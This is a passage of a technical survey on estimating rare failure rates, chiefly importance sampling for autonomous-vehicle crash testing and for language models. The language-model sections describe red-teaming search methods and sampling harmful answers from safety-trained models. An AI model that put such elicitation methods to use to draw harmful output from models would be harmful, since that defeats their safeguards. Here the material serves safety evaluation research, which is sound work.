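The QD-score depends on the choice of grid. If the ten questions each score 0.9, the QD-score is 9 when each falls into its own cell but 0.9 when they all share one. The score can also understate diversity, because similar questions may fail for different reasons. "How long do I have to return a jacket from the sale?" closely resembles the first question, but the chatbot could fail on it for a separate reason, such as not knowing that sale items are excluded.

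Grouping failures by cause is the most useful measure for someone who has to fix them, and the hardest to automate. If a shop's model gives wrong answers because of a document, the shop can update the document, ask the questions again and group those that now get correct answers. Most language model failures can't be traced to a single document. Retraining is the nearest substitute, and Lee and colleagues tried a version of it. They trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse the prompts from each method, then attacked every copy with the prompts from all the methods. The copy trained on prompts from their own method was the most resistant to the other reinforcement-learning methods, while none of the other copies could resist theirs. This suggests that their method found causes the others had missed, but it is not conclusive, because training on refusals may also make a model more cautious in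 general.

In driving, testers often measure parameter-space coverage. They divide each parameter's range into intervals and calculate the share of the resulting boxes that contain at least one test. The number of boxes grows as quickly as the grid of starting conditions did at the crosswalk. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that avoid fixed boxes, including GUARD and PhysCov. GUARD uses a statistical model to find the boundaries between regions. PhysCov combines the vehicle's dynamics with its sensor readings to work out which part of its surroundings matters at each moment.

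Yildiz and colleagues measure coverage against a list of conflicts from SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving. People label short clips from a car's camera with the conflicts shown, and a vision-language model learns to label more clips. A small model then learns to predict the labels from data the car's sensors already produce. The printed categories add up to 96 types of conflict, including 17 kinds of rear-end conflict and 4 kinds of head-on conflict. A dataset with no head-on conflicts could still cover 96% of these types, compared with 92% of the 13 broader categories.

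### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

Ecologists have long used how often they saw each known species to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Here a "species" is any category of behaviour that the tester chooses to distinguish.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next input will reveal a new species. If $n$ inputs have revealed $f_1$ species exactly once each, the estimate is

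$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because, if we compare each input with all the others, only those whose species appeared once would have been discoveries. These inputs make up $f_1/n$ of the total.

Suppose a question writer with fixed settings produces 2,000 independent questions and 100 of them cause failures. A tester sorts the failures into 12 types, which occurred 40, 21, 12, 8, 6, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four types occurred once, so the next question has about a $4/2{,}000$, or 0.2%, chance of revealing a new type. About 4% of this writer's failures therefore belong to types the tester has not yet seen.

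This doesn't give the number of such types. A related estimate by the statistician Anne Chao also uses $f_2$, the number of types seen twice, and gives a minimum of roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, which here is $16/4=4$. There could be many more if each is very rare. The result also depends on how the tester sorts the failures. If a colleague decides that the four single cases are variants of known types, $f_1$ drops to zero and no types appear to be missing.

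Even when testing has found no failures, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). An error would count as a new species, so finding one cannot be more likely than finding a new species of any kind. If 20 execution paths have each appeared exactly once in 100,000 inputs, the bound is about 1 in 5,000. The bound is an estimate and applies only to inputs generated in the same way.

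All of this assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A feedback-directed fuzzer violates this assumption because it saves inputs that reached something new and mutates them to produce the next ones. *STADS* calls the result adaptive bias and warns of sudden surges in the number of species. A fuzzer may find nothing new for hours, causing the estimate to fall towards zero, before one lucky mutation passes a check in the program and makes dozens of new paths reachable.

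Red-teaming searches can have the same problem. An attacker that discovers a new type of failure usually produces variants of it straight away. The type has then been seen more than once, so $f_1$ falls even if the attacker has explored very little. In Shelar and Desell's concentrated runs, paraphrases of a few seeds could have produced a reassuringly low estimate in this way.

Testers can avoid the bias by drawing a new independent sample from the attacker after training stops and applying the estimate only to that sample. This would work for the attacker of Lee and colleagues, for example. The estimate would then be valid for the prompts that this attacker writes, but it would miss any type of failure that the attacker never produces.

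### A full grid and real use

All these measures depend on the choice of categories or similarity measure, and none of them records how often users encounter each category. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) tested a pedestrian detector on 1,000 camera frames from urban driving. Hüger scored each frame's risk by adding up weights for conditions such as small or distant pedestrians, pedestrians close to vehicles, and glare, then selected the 200 highest-scoring frames. The detector missed at least one pedestrian under a risky condition in 98.5% of these frames, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames.

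Hüger warns against reading the 98.5% as a measure of general performance. A frame counted only if it had at least one of the listed conditions, and 63% of all frames had none, so a random sample was unlikely to score much above 37%. The detector missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the selected frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). Ranking by a single score also excluded glare, which appeared in about three of the 1,000 frames, because frames with other conditions scored higher.

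An archive would have included a place for glare, but it would have given glare the same space as much more common conditions. An archive also doesn't record how often a system fails within a cell, because it keeps only the worst case. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts in each of two cells, and 600 prompts lead to failures in the first cell but only one does in the second. If the worst answer in each cell scores 0.95, the two cells look identical in the archive. To estimate how often the system fails in real use, testers would need an unselected sample from each cell and the share of real use that falls into it, as with the critical regions in the braking study.

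## Converting searched driving failures into crash rates

Engineers can test a car mostly in dangerous situations and still estimate how often it would crash in ordinary traffic, as long as they know how much they have overrepresented each situation. The standard method is importance sampling, which weights each crash by $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is how likely situation $x$ is in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is how likely it is in the tests.

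### Weighting each crash

The failure probability is the average of the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}$ over situations from the exposure model. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ turns it into an average over situations from the proposal distribution:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int \mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}\,p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}\,w(x)\big].$$

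With $N$ runs drawn from $q$, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{x_i\in F\}\,w(x_i).$$

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously close to a car once in 10,000 encounters. The car crashes in one out of ten of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters. Engineers run 1,000 simulations and make half of them dangerous cut-ins. Each cut-in is weighted by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 50 runs end in a crash, and the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The number of crashes has a standard deviation of about 7, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 14%. Random simulation would need about 5.3 million runs for the same precision.

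In general, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}\,w(x)^2\big]-P_{\text{fail}}^2\Big).$$

Because the variance of the estimate depends on the squared weights, a proposal that causes more crashes can still give a worse estimate if a few of those crashes have very large weights. The ideal proposal is $p(x\mid\text{failure})$. Every run would then crash and have a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the crash rate. Engineers can't use this proposal directly, because its formula contains $P_{\text{fail}}$, the unknown they are trying to estimate, but they can try to approximate it.

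The estimate is valid only under four conditions. Engineers must be able to calculate $p(x)$, and they must know $q(x)$ for every run they count. The proposal must give some probability to every situation that can occur in traffic and end in a crash, because weighting cannot account for crashes that are never sampled. Finally, the simulator must be faithful, because weights correct only how often a situation occurs. If the real car crashes in two out of ten cut-ins and the simulated car in only one, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate. The same algebra applies to prompts if testers of a language model assume a distribution of inputs.

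For a run with many steps, the weight is a product of ratios, one per step. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out that the simulator's transition probabilities appear in both $p$ and $q$ and cancel out. Engineers therefore need only the probabilities of the disturbances they control to compute the weight.

### From found crashes to a fresh sample

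A list of crashes found by tree search or an evolutionary algorithm doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself. The exposure model and the evidence that the simulator is faithful must both come from elsewhere. The list has no usable $q(x)$, because each result depends on earlier ones, and it may miss whole regions of crashes. Engineers also can't add up the natural probabilities of the listed crashes, because any exact scenario has probability zero when speeds and positions are continuous.

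The list can still help engineers decide where to aim a proposal. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that could use it this way. The procedure trains a neural network on runs labelled dangerous or safe, so that the network learns roughly where the dangerous region lies. An optimiser then finds the most likely point in that region, sets aside the part of the region that this point covers, and repeats until nothing is left. The procedure centres a bell curve on each of these points, called dominating points, draws a new sample from the mixture of the curves, and weights the failures in that sample.

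Crashes found by a tree search could go into the training data, because the earlier runs only determine where the proposal distribution puts its probability. Every run counted in the estimate comes from a distribution that the engineers fixed beforehand and can calculate. In experiments, the method reached a 10% relative error with 43 times fewer runs than random sampling, and the saving was more than 600-fold for a traffic-sign classifier. The version the researchers describe assumes that the exposure model is itself a normal distribution.

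### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method improves a proposal in rounds. Engineers choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings and run a batch of simulations. They then change the settings to make the crashes they observed more probable, counting each crash by its weight. If the family consists of exponential distributions, for example, the new mean is the weighted average over the crashes:

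$$m_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{x_i\in F\}\,w(x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{x_i\in F\}\,w(x_i)}.$$

This moves the proposal towards $p(x\mid\text{failure})$, as far as the chosen family of distributions allows. If the first batch contains too few crashes, engineers can count the most dangerous 1% of runs as failures and tighten the definition in later rounds.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied the method to cut-ins, testing a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Their exposure model is a naturalistic driving model, a statistical description of how people drive in everyday traffic. They extracted 403,581 lane changes from recordings made by cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the recording car was closing in on the vehicle that moved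 in front of it. They described each cut-in by that vehicle's speed, the gap between the two vehicles, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

| Event | Miles needed in natural driving | Miles needed with importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to the other vehicle | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
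| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The target precision was an 80% confidence interval reaching no more than 20% above or below the estimate, close to the precision in the worked example. The weighting accounts for only part of the speed-up. For the first event, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from not simulating the driving between lane changes, which averages more than seven miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both contributions.

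In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied a much larger problem, with six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers in traffic videos. Their exposure model has about 500 dimensions by their count, covering the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, along with 404 network weights that influence how the other drivers behave. They estimated how often the time to collision would fall below a threshold.

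| Threshold | Random sampling, 1.3 million runs | Random sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The figures are dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors. For the rarest event, which occurred in about 1 in 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy method had a clearly smaller error than random sampling with the same number of runs. However, training the proposal distribution took another 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs, including those for training, for random sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.6 per million, roughly half the cross-entropy method's. Training takes fewer runs when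 the settings carry over to another system. For a second driving program, which used camera images, 20,000 training runs were enough.

In experiments by O'Kelly and colleagues, the trained proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, a far smaller gain than Zhao and colleagues obtained with three variables. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the proposal could move from the exposure model, because otherwise the weights would have become numerically unstable and the simulated drivers would have behaved less like people.

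### Traffic that turns dangerous at critical moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a method that changes the traffic much less. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding vehicle chooses among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. It nearly always draws its choice from a naturalistic driving model. When a nearby vehicle could soon cause a crash, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a particular dangerous manoeuvre, while the other vehicles continue to follow the naturalistic model.

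Suppose drivers would make that manoeuvre once in 10,000 such moments, and the network raises the probability to 20%. If the vehicle makes the manoeuvre, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. Every step with natural traffic contributes a factor of 1. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) writes the sampling distribution as $q(x)=q(x_c)\,p(x_{-c})$, where $x_c$ is the critical variables and $x_{-c}$ is the rest. The weight therefore reduces to $p(x_c)/q(x_c)$, however long the drive is.

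The network is hard to train because almost no driving steps contain information about crashes. In a preliminary test, Feng and colleagues trained networks simply to cause crashes, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uncritical steps from the training data and connects the critical ones directly. For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the steps. The reward for the main task is

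$$r(x)=-\mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}\,w_{\pi}(x)\,w_{b}(x),$$

where $w_\pi$ is the run's weight under the proposal in training and $w_b$ is its weight under the distribution that supplies the training runs. The average reward over those runs is $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\pi}[\mathbb{1}\{x\in F\}\,w_\pi(x)^2]$. Apart from the sign, this is the part of the variance formula that depends on the proposal, so increasing the reward makes the crash-rate estimate more precise.

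The table gives the number of test drives needed for a confidence interval reaching 30% above and below the estimate.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
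| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track trials, a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual vehicles. These trials produced the upper end of the reported speedup of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but they used a simplified traffic model. With the full model, Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps, which they considered too many for a university group. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the trials did not test whether its sensors could detect other vehicles.

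The researchers checked the weighting in simulation by running 234 million drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million in trained traffic. The trained traffic caused about 10,000 crashes, and after weighting, its crash rate agreed with the rate in natural traffic. This is good evidence for the overall rate but weaker evidence for the rates of individual crash types, because the natural drives contained only about 37 crashes to compare with.

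Later work has tried to adapt the evaluation to the car being tested. Critical moments are chosen using a surrogate, a simple model of how the car will react, and a car that reacts differently will produce more uneven weights. Yang and colleagues correct for this after the tests with control variates, quantities with a known average that rise and fall with the test results. Subtracting them cancels some of the chance variation. With ten proposals and a ten-second scenario, a full set would contain $10^{102}$ control variates, so Yang and colleagues construct only those for the critical moments. The correction made the evaluation more efficient by about another factor of ten. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) compares an adaptive test environment with the earlier kind for three vehicles.

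More recently, researchers have used generative models as samplers, as Warner and colleagues did in 2026 with a commercial truck planner. Calculating the exact $q(x)$ of each sample from a diffusion model takes considerable extra work. Warner and colleagues found no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so the collision rate is probably below 0.15% under the assumed sensor errors. This bound is too loose to check a weighted estimate of a much smaller rate.

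### Weights that degenerate

Small changes to many variables can ruin an estimate. Suppose the exposure model gives every disturbance a bell curve, and the proposal shifts the centre of each curve by a fraction $\delta$ of its standard deviation. If the shift has nothing to do with whether a run ends in a crash, $N$ weighted runs are worth only about

$$N\,e^{-d\delta^2}$$

natural runs, where $d$ is the number of variables. A 100-step crosswalk run with one pedestrian has 600 variables. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each, 1,000 runs are worth between two and three natural runs. With a shift of 0.2, more than 26 billion runs would be worth one. Most runs then have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few that don't.

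Changing only the critical variables avoids most of this loss. If the proposal shifts the six variables of a single step by 0.2 standard deviations and leaves the other 594 unchanged, 1,000 runs still have an effective sample size of nearly 800. But if the measure of criticality doesn't capture a type of danger, traffic in those situations stays natural, and crashes of that type remain as rare in the test as on the road.

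### A missed failure region

A missed failure region can leave no visible sign in the results, unlike degenerate weights, which usually show up as a handful of runs dominating the sum. Suppose the car in the worked example has a second weakness: once in 20,000 encounters, the vehicle ahead swerves aside and reveals a stopped car, and the car under test crashes in six out of ten of these cases. This adds 3 crashes per 100,000 encounters, so the true rate is 4 in 100,000. If the engineers' proposal never generates a stopped car, their 1,000 runs still contain about 50 crashes, and the estimate remains 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 14%. With 100,000 runs, the standard error falls to 1.4%, but the estimate is still a quarter of the true rate.

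If the non-cut-in half of the runs includes the second situation at its natural frequency, the estimate is correct when averaged over many tests. But engineers normally run only one test, and the change barely improves a typical one. About 98.5% of 1,000-run tests will contain no crash into a stopped car and will give the same low estimate as before. The other 1.5% will normally contain one such crash with a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 500.

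*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even in one dimension. Suppose $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if $x$ is at least 4 or at most −3.6. The true failure probability is about 19 in 100,000. A proposal centred on 4 will almost certainly give an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, because each run has only around a 1 in 70 trillion chance of producing a value below −3.6. The measured relative error will look small because all the observed failures come from the same side.

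The cross-entropy method can miss a region of failures because it adjusts its proposal distribution to the failures already found. A single bell curve also cannot cover two distant regions well. In seven of O'Kelly and colleagues' eight comparisons, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the estimate from their largest random sample. Most of the gaps are within the margin of error, and the comparisons are not independent because the same dangerous runs count towards several thresholds. Still, a partly missed region would produce this pattern, and in two of the comparisons the gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

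Feng and colleagues found that their system underestimated the crash rate when the network learned from traffic it generated itself. The only reward in that system was a penalty for crashes. A network that stopped producing a heavily weighted kind of crash therefore stopped receiving the penalty, and nothing in its training data showed that the crash was still possible. The researchers solved the problem by collecting all training data with a fixed policy, which made the dangerous manoeuvre with 1% probability at critical moments and otherwise followed natural behaviour.

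### Mixtures and upper bounds

One safeguard is to draw some of the runs directly from the exposure model $p$. If a share $\alpha$ comes from $p$, the proposal becomes $\alpha p(x)+(1-\alpha)q(x)$, and no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. Corso and colleagues (2022) call this defensive importance sampling. In the worst case, an estimate from $N$ such runs is about as precise as one from $\alpha N$ natural runs.

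That guarantee prevents enormous weights, but it does little to reveal a missed region in a short test. With $\alpha=10\%$, a test of 1,000 runs contains only 100 natural ones. The engineers would need about 100,000 natural runs, and so a million in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash into a stopped car.

A set of trained proposals is more likely to cover different regions than a single one. Corso and colleagues train several and divide $p(x)$ by the average density of all the proposals, instead of the density of the one that produced the run. A crash that one proposal almost never generates then gets a moderate weight if another generates it often. This lowers the variance, but the estimate still omits any region that every proposal misses.

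Arief and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee in their 2021 paper by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that larger region. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

The guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a situation leads to failure, so does any situation at least as extreme in every variable. One safe run therefore proves that all milder situations are safe, and the classifier can treat everything else as potentially dangerous. The assumption is plausible for a cut-in, where a smaller gap and a faster approach should both make a crash more likely. It can fail at a crosswalk, because a car may hit a pedestrian who walks but miss one who runs across before it arrives.

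An upper bound is also less useful for choosing between designs. Prototypes often have similar failure rates, and comparing two loose bounds may not show which prototype is safer. Arief and colleagues developed their 2022 method partly for this reason. It gives a tighter estimate but loses the guarantee, because it assumes that the classifier has learned the dangerous region well.

### How well the traffic model is known

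An error in $p(x)$ produces a corresponding error in the estimated crash rate. If dangerous cut-ins actually occur once in 3,000 encounters, the true rate in the original example is 1 in 30,000, but the engineers will still report 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 14%. The standard error measures only the uncertainty from the limited number of simulations.

The traffic model has the least data on the most dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues estimated the frequency of lane changes from about 1.3 million miles of driving. They cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States and 2.99 trillion miles of driving in 2013, or one crash per 5 to 12 million miles, so their recordings probably contained none. The model's predictions for the worst cut-ins come from extending a curve fitted to ordinary ones.

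The choice of curve can matter a great deal, because two curves that are similar for common values can be very different for rare ones. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 exceeds 10 about 45 times in a million, while a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 does so about 570 times in a million. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution fitted the inverse of the time to collision almost equally well, and chose the exponential for simplicity.

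Weighted and random simulation use the same traffic model, so agreement between them cannot reveal errors in that model. Zhao et al., O'Kelly et al. and Feng et al. all rely on this comparison to check their estimates. Feng et al. argue that their results represent real-world safety because their traffic model comes entirely from naturalistic driving data, but a model can match ordinary speeds and gaps and still get the frequency of crashes wrong.

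A direct check would compare simulated crashes with police records, and the figures from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough version. Their target precision implies about 41 crashes in 47.1 million simulated miles, or one per 1.1 million miles. The simulated car, despite its emergency brakes, therefore crashed roughly 4 to 11 times as often as national figures for lane-change crashes suggest. The model may generate too many dangerous cut-ins. The gap could also arise because many minor crashes go unreported, the simulated braking system is only an approximation, or the vehicle that cuts in holds its speed whatever happens behind it. A better check would replace the automated car with a realistic model of a human driver and compare the rate, type and severity of its crashes with the records for similar roads.

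Such a check needs a lot of data. At the US average of one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles, estimating the overall crash rate to within 10% takes about 53 million miles of driving, and far more for one type of crash. Sensors at fixed locations can add data for particular places. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the University of Michigan test centre collects traffic data for its simulations at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. But recordings of human traffic don't show how people will behave around automated cars, a limitation O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in their own data.

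Engineers can often reuse the old runs if they later get a better exposure model. In the worked example, changing the frequency of cut-ins from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000 raises each crash's weight from 0.0002 to about 0.00067, and the same 50 crashes give a corrected rate of 1 in 30,000. Engineers can recalculate the rate for another city in the same way, if the original proposal covered the situations that matter there.

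Reweighting cannot add situations that the simulation left out. Feng and colleagues mainly model moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and leave conditions such as weather to future extensions. A crash that happens only in fog has zero probability under such a model, so drawing more runs from $p$ will never reveal it.

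## Estimating rare failure rates of language models on an assumed input distribution

A language model can have a low failure rate for two reasons. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B fails in one out of 10,000 answers to any prompt. Both fail at the same rate in ordinary use, but repeating a request helps an attacker only against model B. Searching over prompts could reveal which ones make model A fail, but it would not help with model B, which is equally likely to fail on every prompt.

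The failure probability combines both kinds of rarity:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x p(x)\,e(x),\qquad e(x)=\sum_o \pi(o\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}\{o\text{ is a failure}\}.$$

Here $\pi(o\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and $e(x)$ is the prompt's elicitation probability. Model A has $e(x)=1$ on a few prompts, and model B has $e(x)=0.0001$ on every prompt.

Importance sampling can in principle deal with both. If testers draw prompts from $q(x)$ and answers from some failure-prone distribution $\rho(o\mid x)$, each failure gets the weight

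$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\times\frac{\pi(o\mid x)}{\rho(o\mid x)}.$$

The second ratio is easy to compute because a language model writes its answer one token at a time and calculates a probability for each token. Multiplying these gives the exact probability of the whole answer. Engineers don't have such exact probabilities for traffic. The first ratio needs $p(x)$, which cannot be computed from the model because users write the prompts.

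Even very rare failures matter because people use language models so much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour too rare to appear in testing will still occur regularly once the public uses a model.

### Rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures like model A's by defining $p(x)$ themselves. They used eight distributions of prompts, each of which draws every token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words chosen at random according to their frequency, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation.

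Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and defined a failure as the model choosing one particular token to come next. The models always picked the token with the highest score, so whether a failure occurred depended only on the prompt. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution to measure the true probabilities, then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have produced no failures.

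Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first raises the probability of tokens that increase the target's score. For position $i$ in the prompt, it draws from

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\big(s_i(x_i)/T\big),$$

where $s_i$ estimates from gradients how much each token adds to the target's score, and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring tokens. This is the same tilted form that penalised attackers approach in theory. Because the tokens remain independent, the weight $p(x)/q(x)$ is a simple product. The second method changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours prompts with a high target score, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

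Both methods amount to red-teaming with weighted samples. Wu and Hilton point out that testers can turn any red-teaming method into an importance sampler, as long as they can calculate the probability ratios used as weights.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, runs random prompts instead of searching for failing ones, and records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates each token's score. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It counts how many of these would produce the target token. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

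Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. A bell-curve extrapolation did barely better than guessing the same constant every time. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for inputs that produce the rare output. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

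Methods based on activations also have the practical advantage of needing only a sample of prompts, not a formula for $p(x)$. A company with records of past conversations can use them as the sample, even though it has no formula for their distribution.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that outputting a particular single token is an unrealistic example of failure, because a developer could block a dangerous token. Real prompts also don't consist of independent tokens. They suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution, although the prompts it generates would still have to resemble those of users.

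### Grading an estimate of zero

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio of the true probability $P$ to the estimate $\hat P$:

$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1.$$

The penalty is 1.4 points for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance samplers return zero whenever they sample no failing prompt, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before grading them. They needed the true probabilities to fit that formula.

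Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment, where they are the unknowns. They grade the raw estimates with

$$\int_{P}^{\hat P}(t-P)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much more the score penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. With an extra weight that makes common and rare events count equally, $\alpha=1.5$ penalizes the two errors almost equally, and $\alpha=2$ gives nearly the same score as Wu and Hilton's. This method still uses the true probabilities, but only to grade the estimates.

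Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for eight thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100 million, but no step requires observing anything rarer than one in ten. The estimator applies this method to activations. After each step, it refills the set with slightly altered copies of the cases that passed.

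The ranking depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. With $\alpha=1.5$, the new estimator beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than the new estimator because it tends to overestimate. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their lead in the earlier study may be partly due to the adjustment, which no one could make in practice.

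The paper used the same small models and artificial prompts as Wu and Hilton, so it improves how estimates are graded more than how realistic the tests are. Its estimator can reach activations that no actual prompt would produce. The lowest "true" probabilities are also uncertain, since a 1-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, giving a relative standard error of about 48%.

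### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability. They began by sending 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. For each request, they compared a single answer, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

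| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so a single false alarm among 10,000 answers is enough to put a request in the last column. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers. For the other models, the figures alone don't show how many flags were false alarms.

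Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues draw answers from a variant of the target model that is more prone to the behaviour. They then weight each harmful answer by $\pi(o\mid x)/\rho(o\mid x)$, the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the variant. The arithmetic is the same as for the simulated cut-ins. If the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the variant does so half the time, with the same mix of harmful answers, 500 answers from the variant give a precise estimate. The same number from the target would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

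In practice the variant's mix differs from the target's, and the weight for a long answer is a product of many ratios, so the weights can degenerate as they do in long driving simulations. Angell and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method to choose a variant that was prone to harmful answers but still close to the target. With 10 to 20 times fewer answers, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 answers drawn by plain sampling. They found similar savings for flattery and invented facts, testing each with 20 harmless but leading questions.

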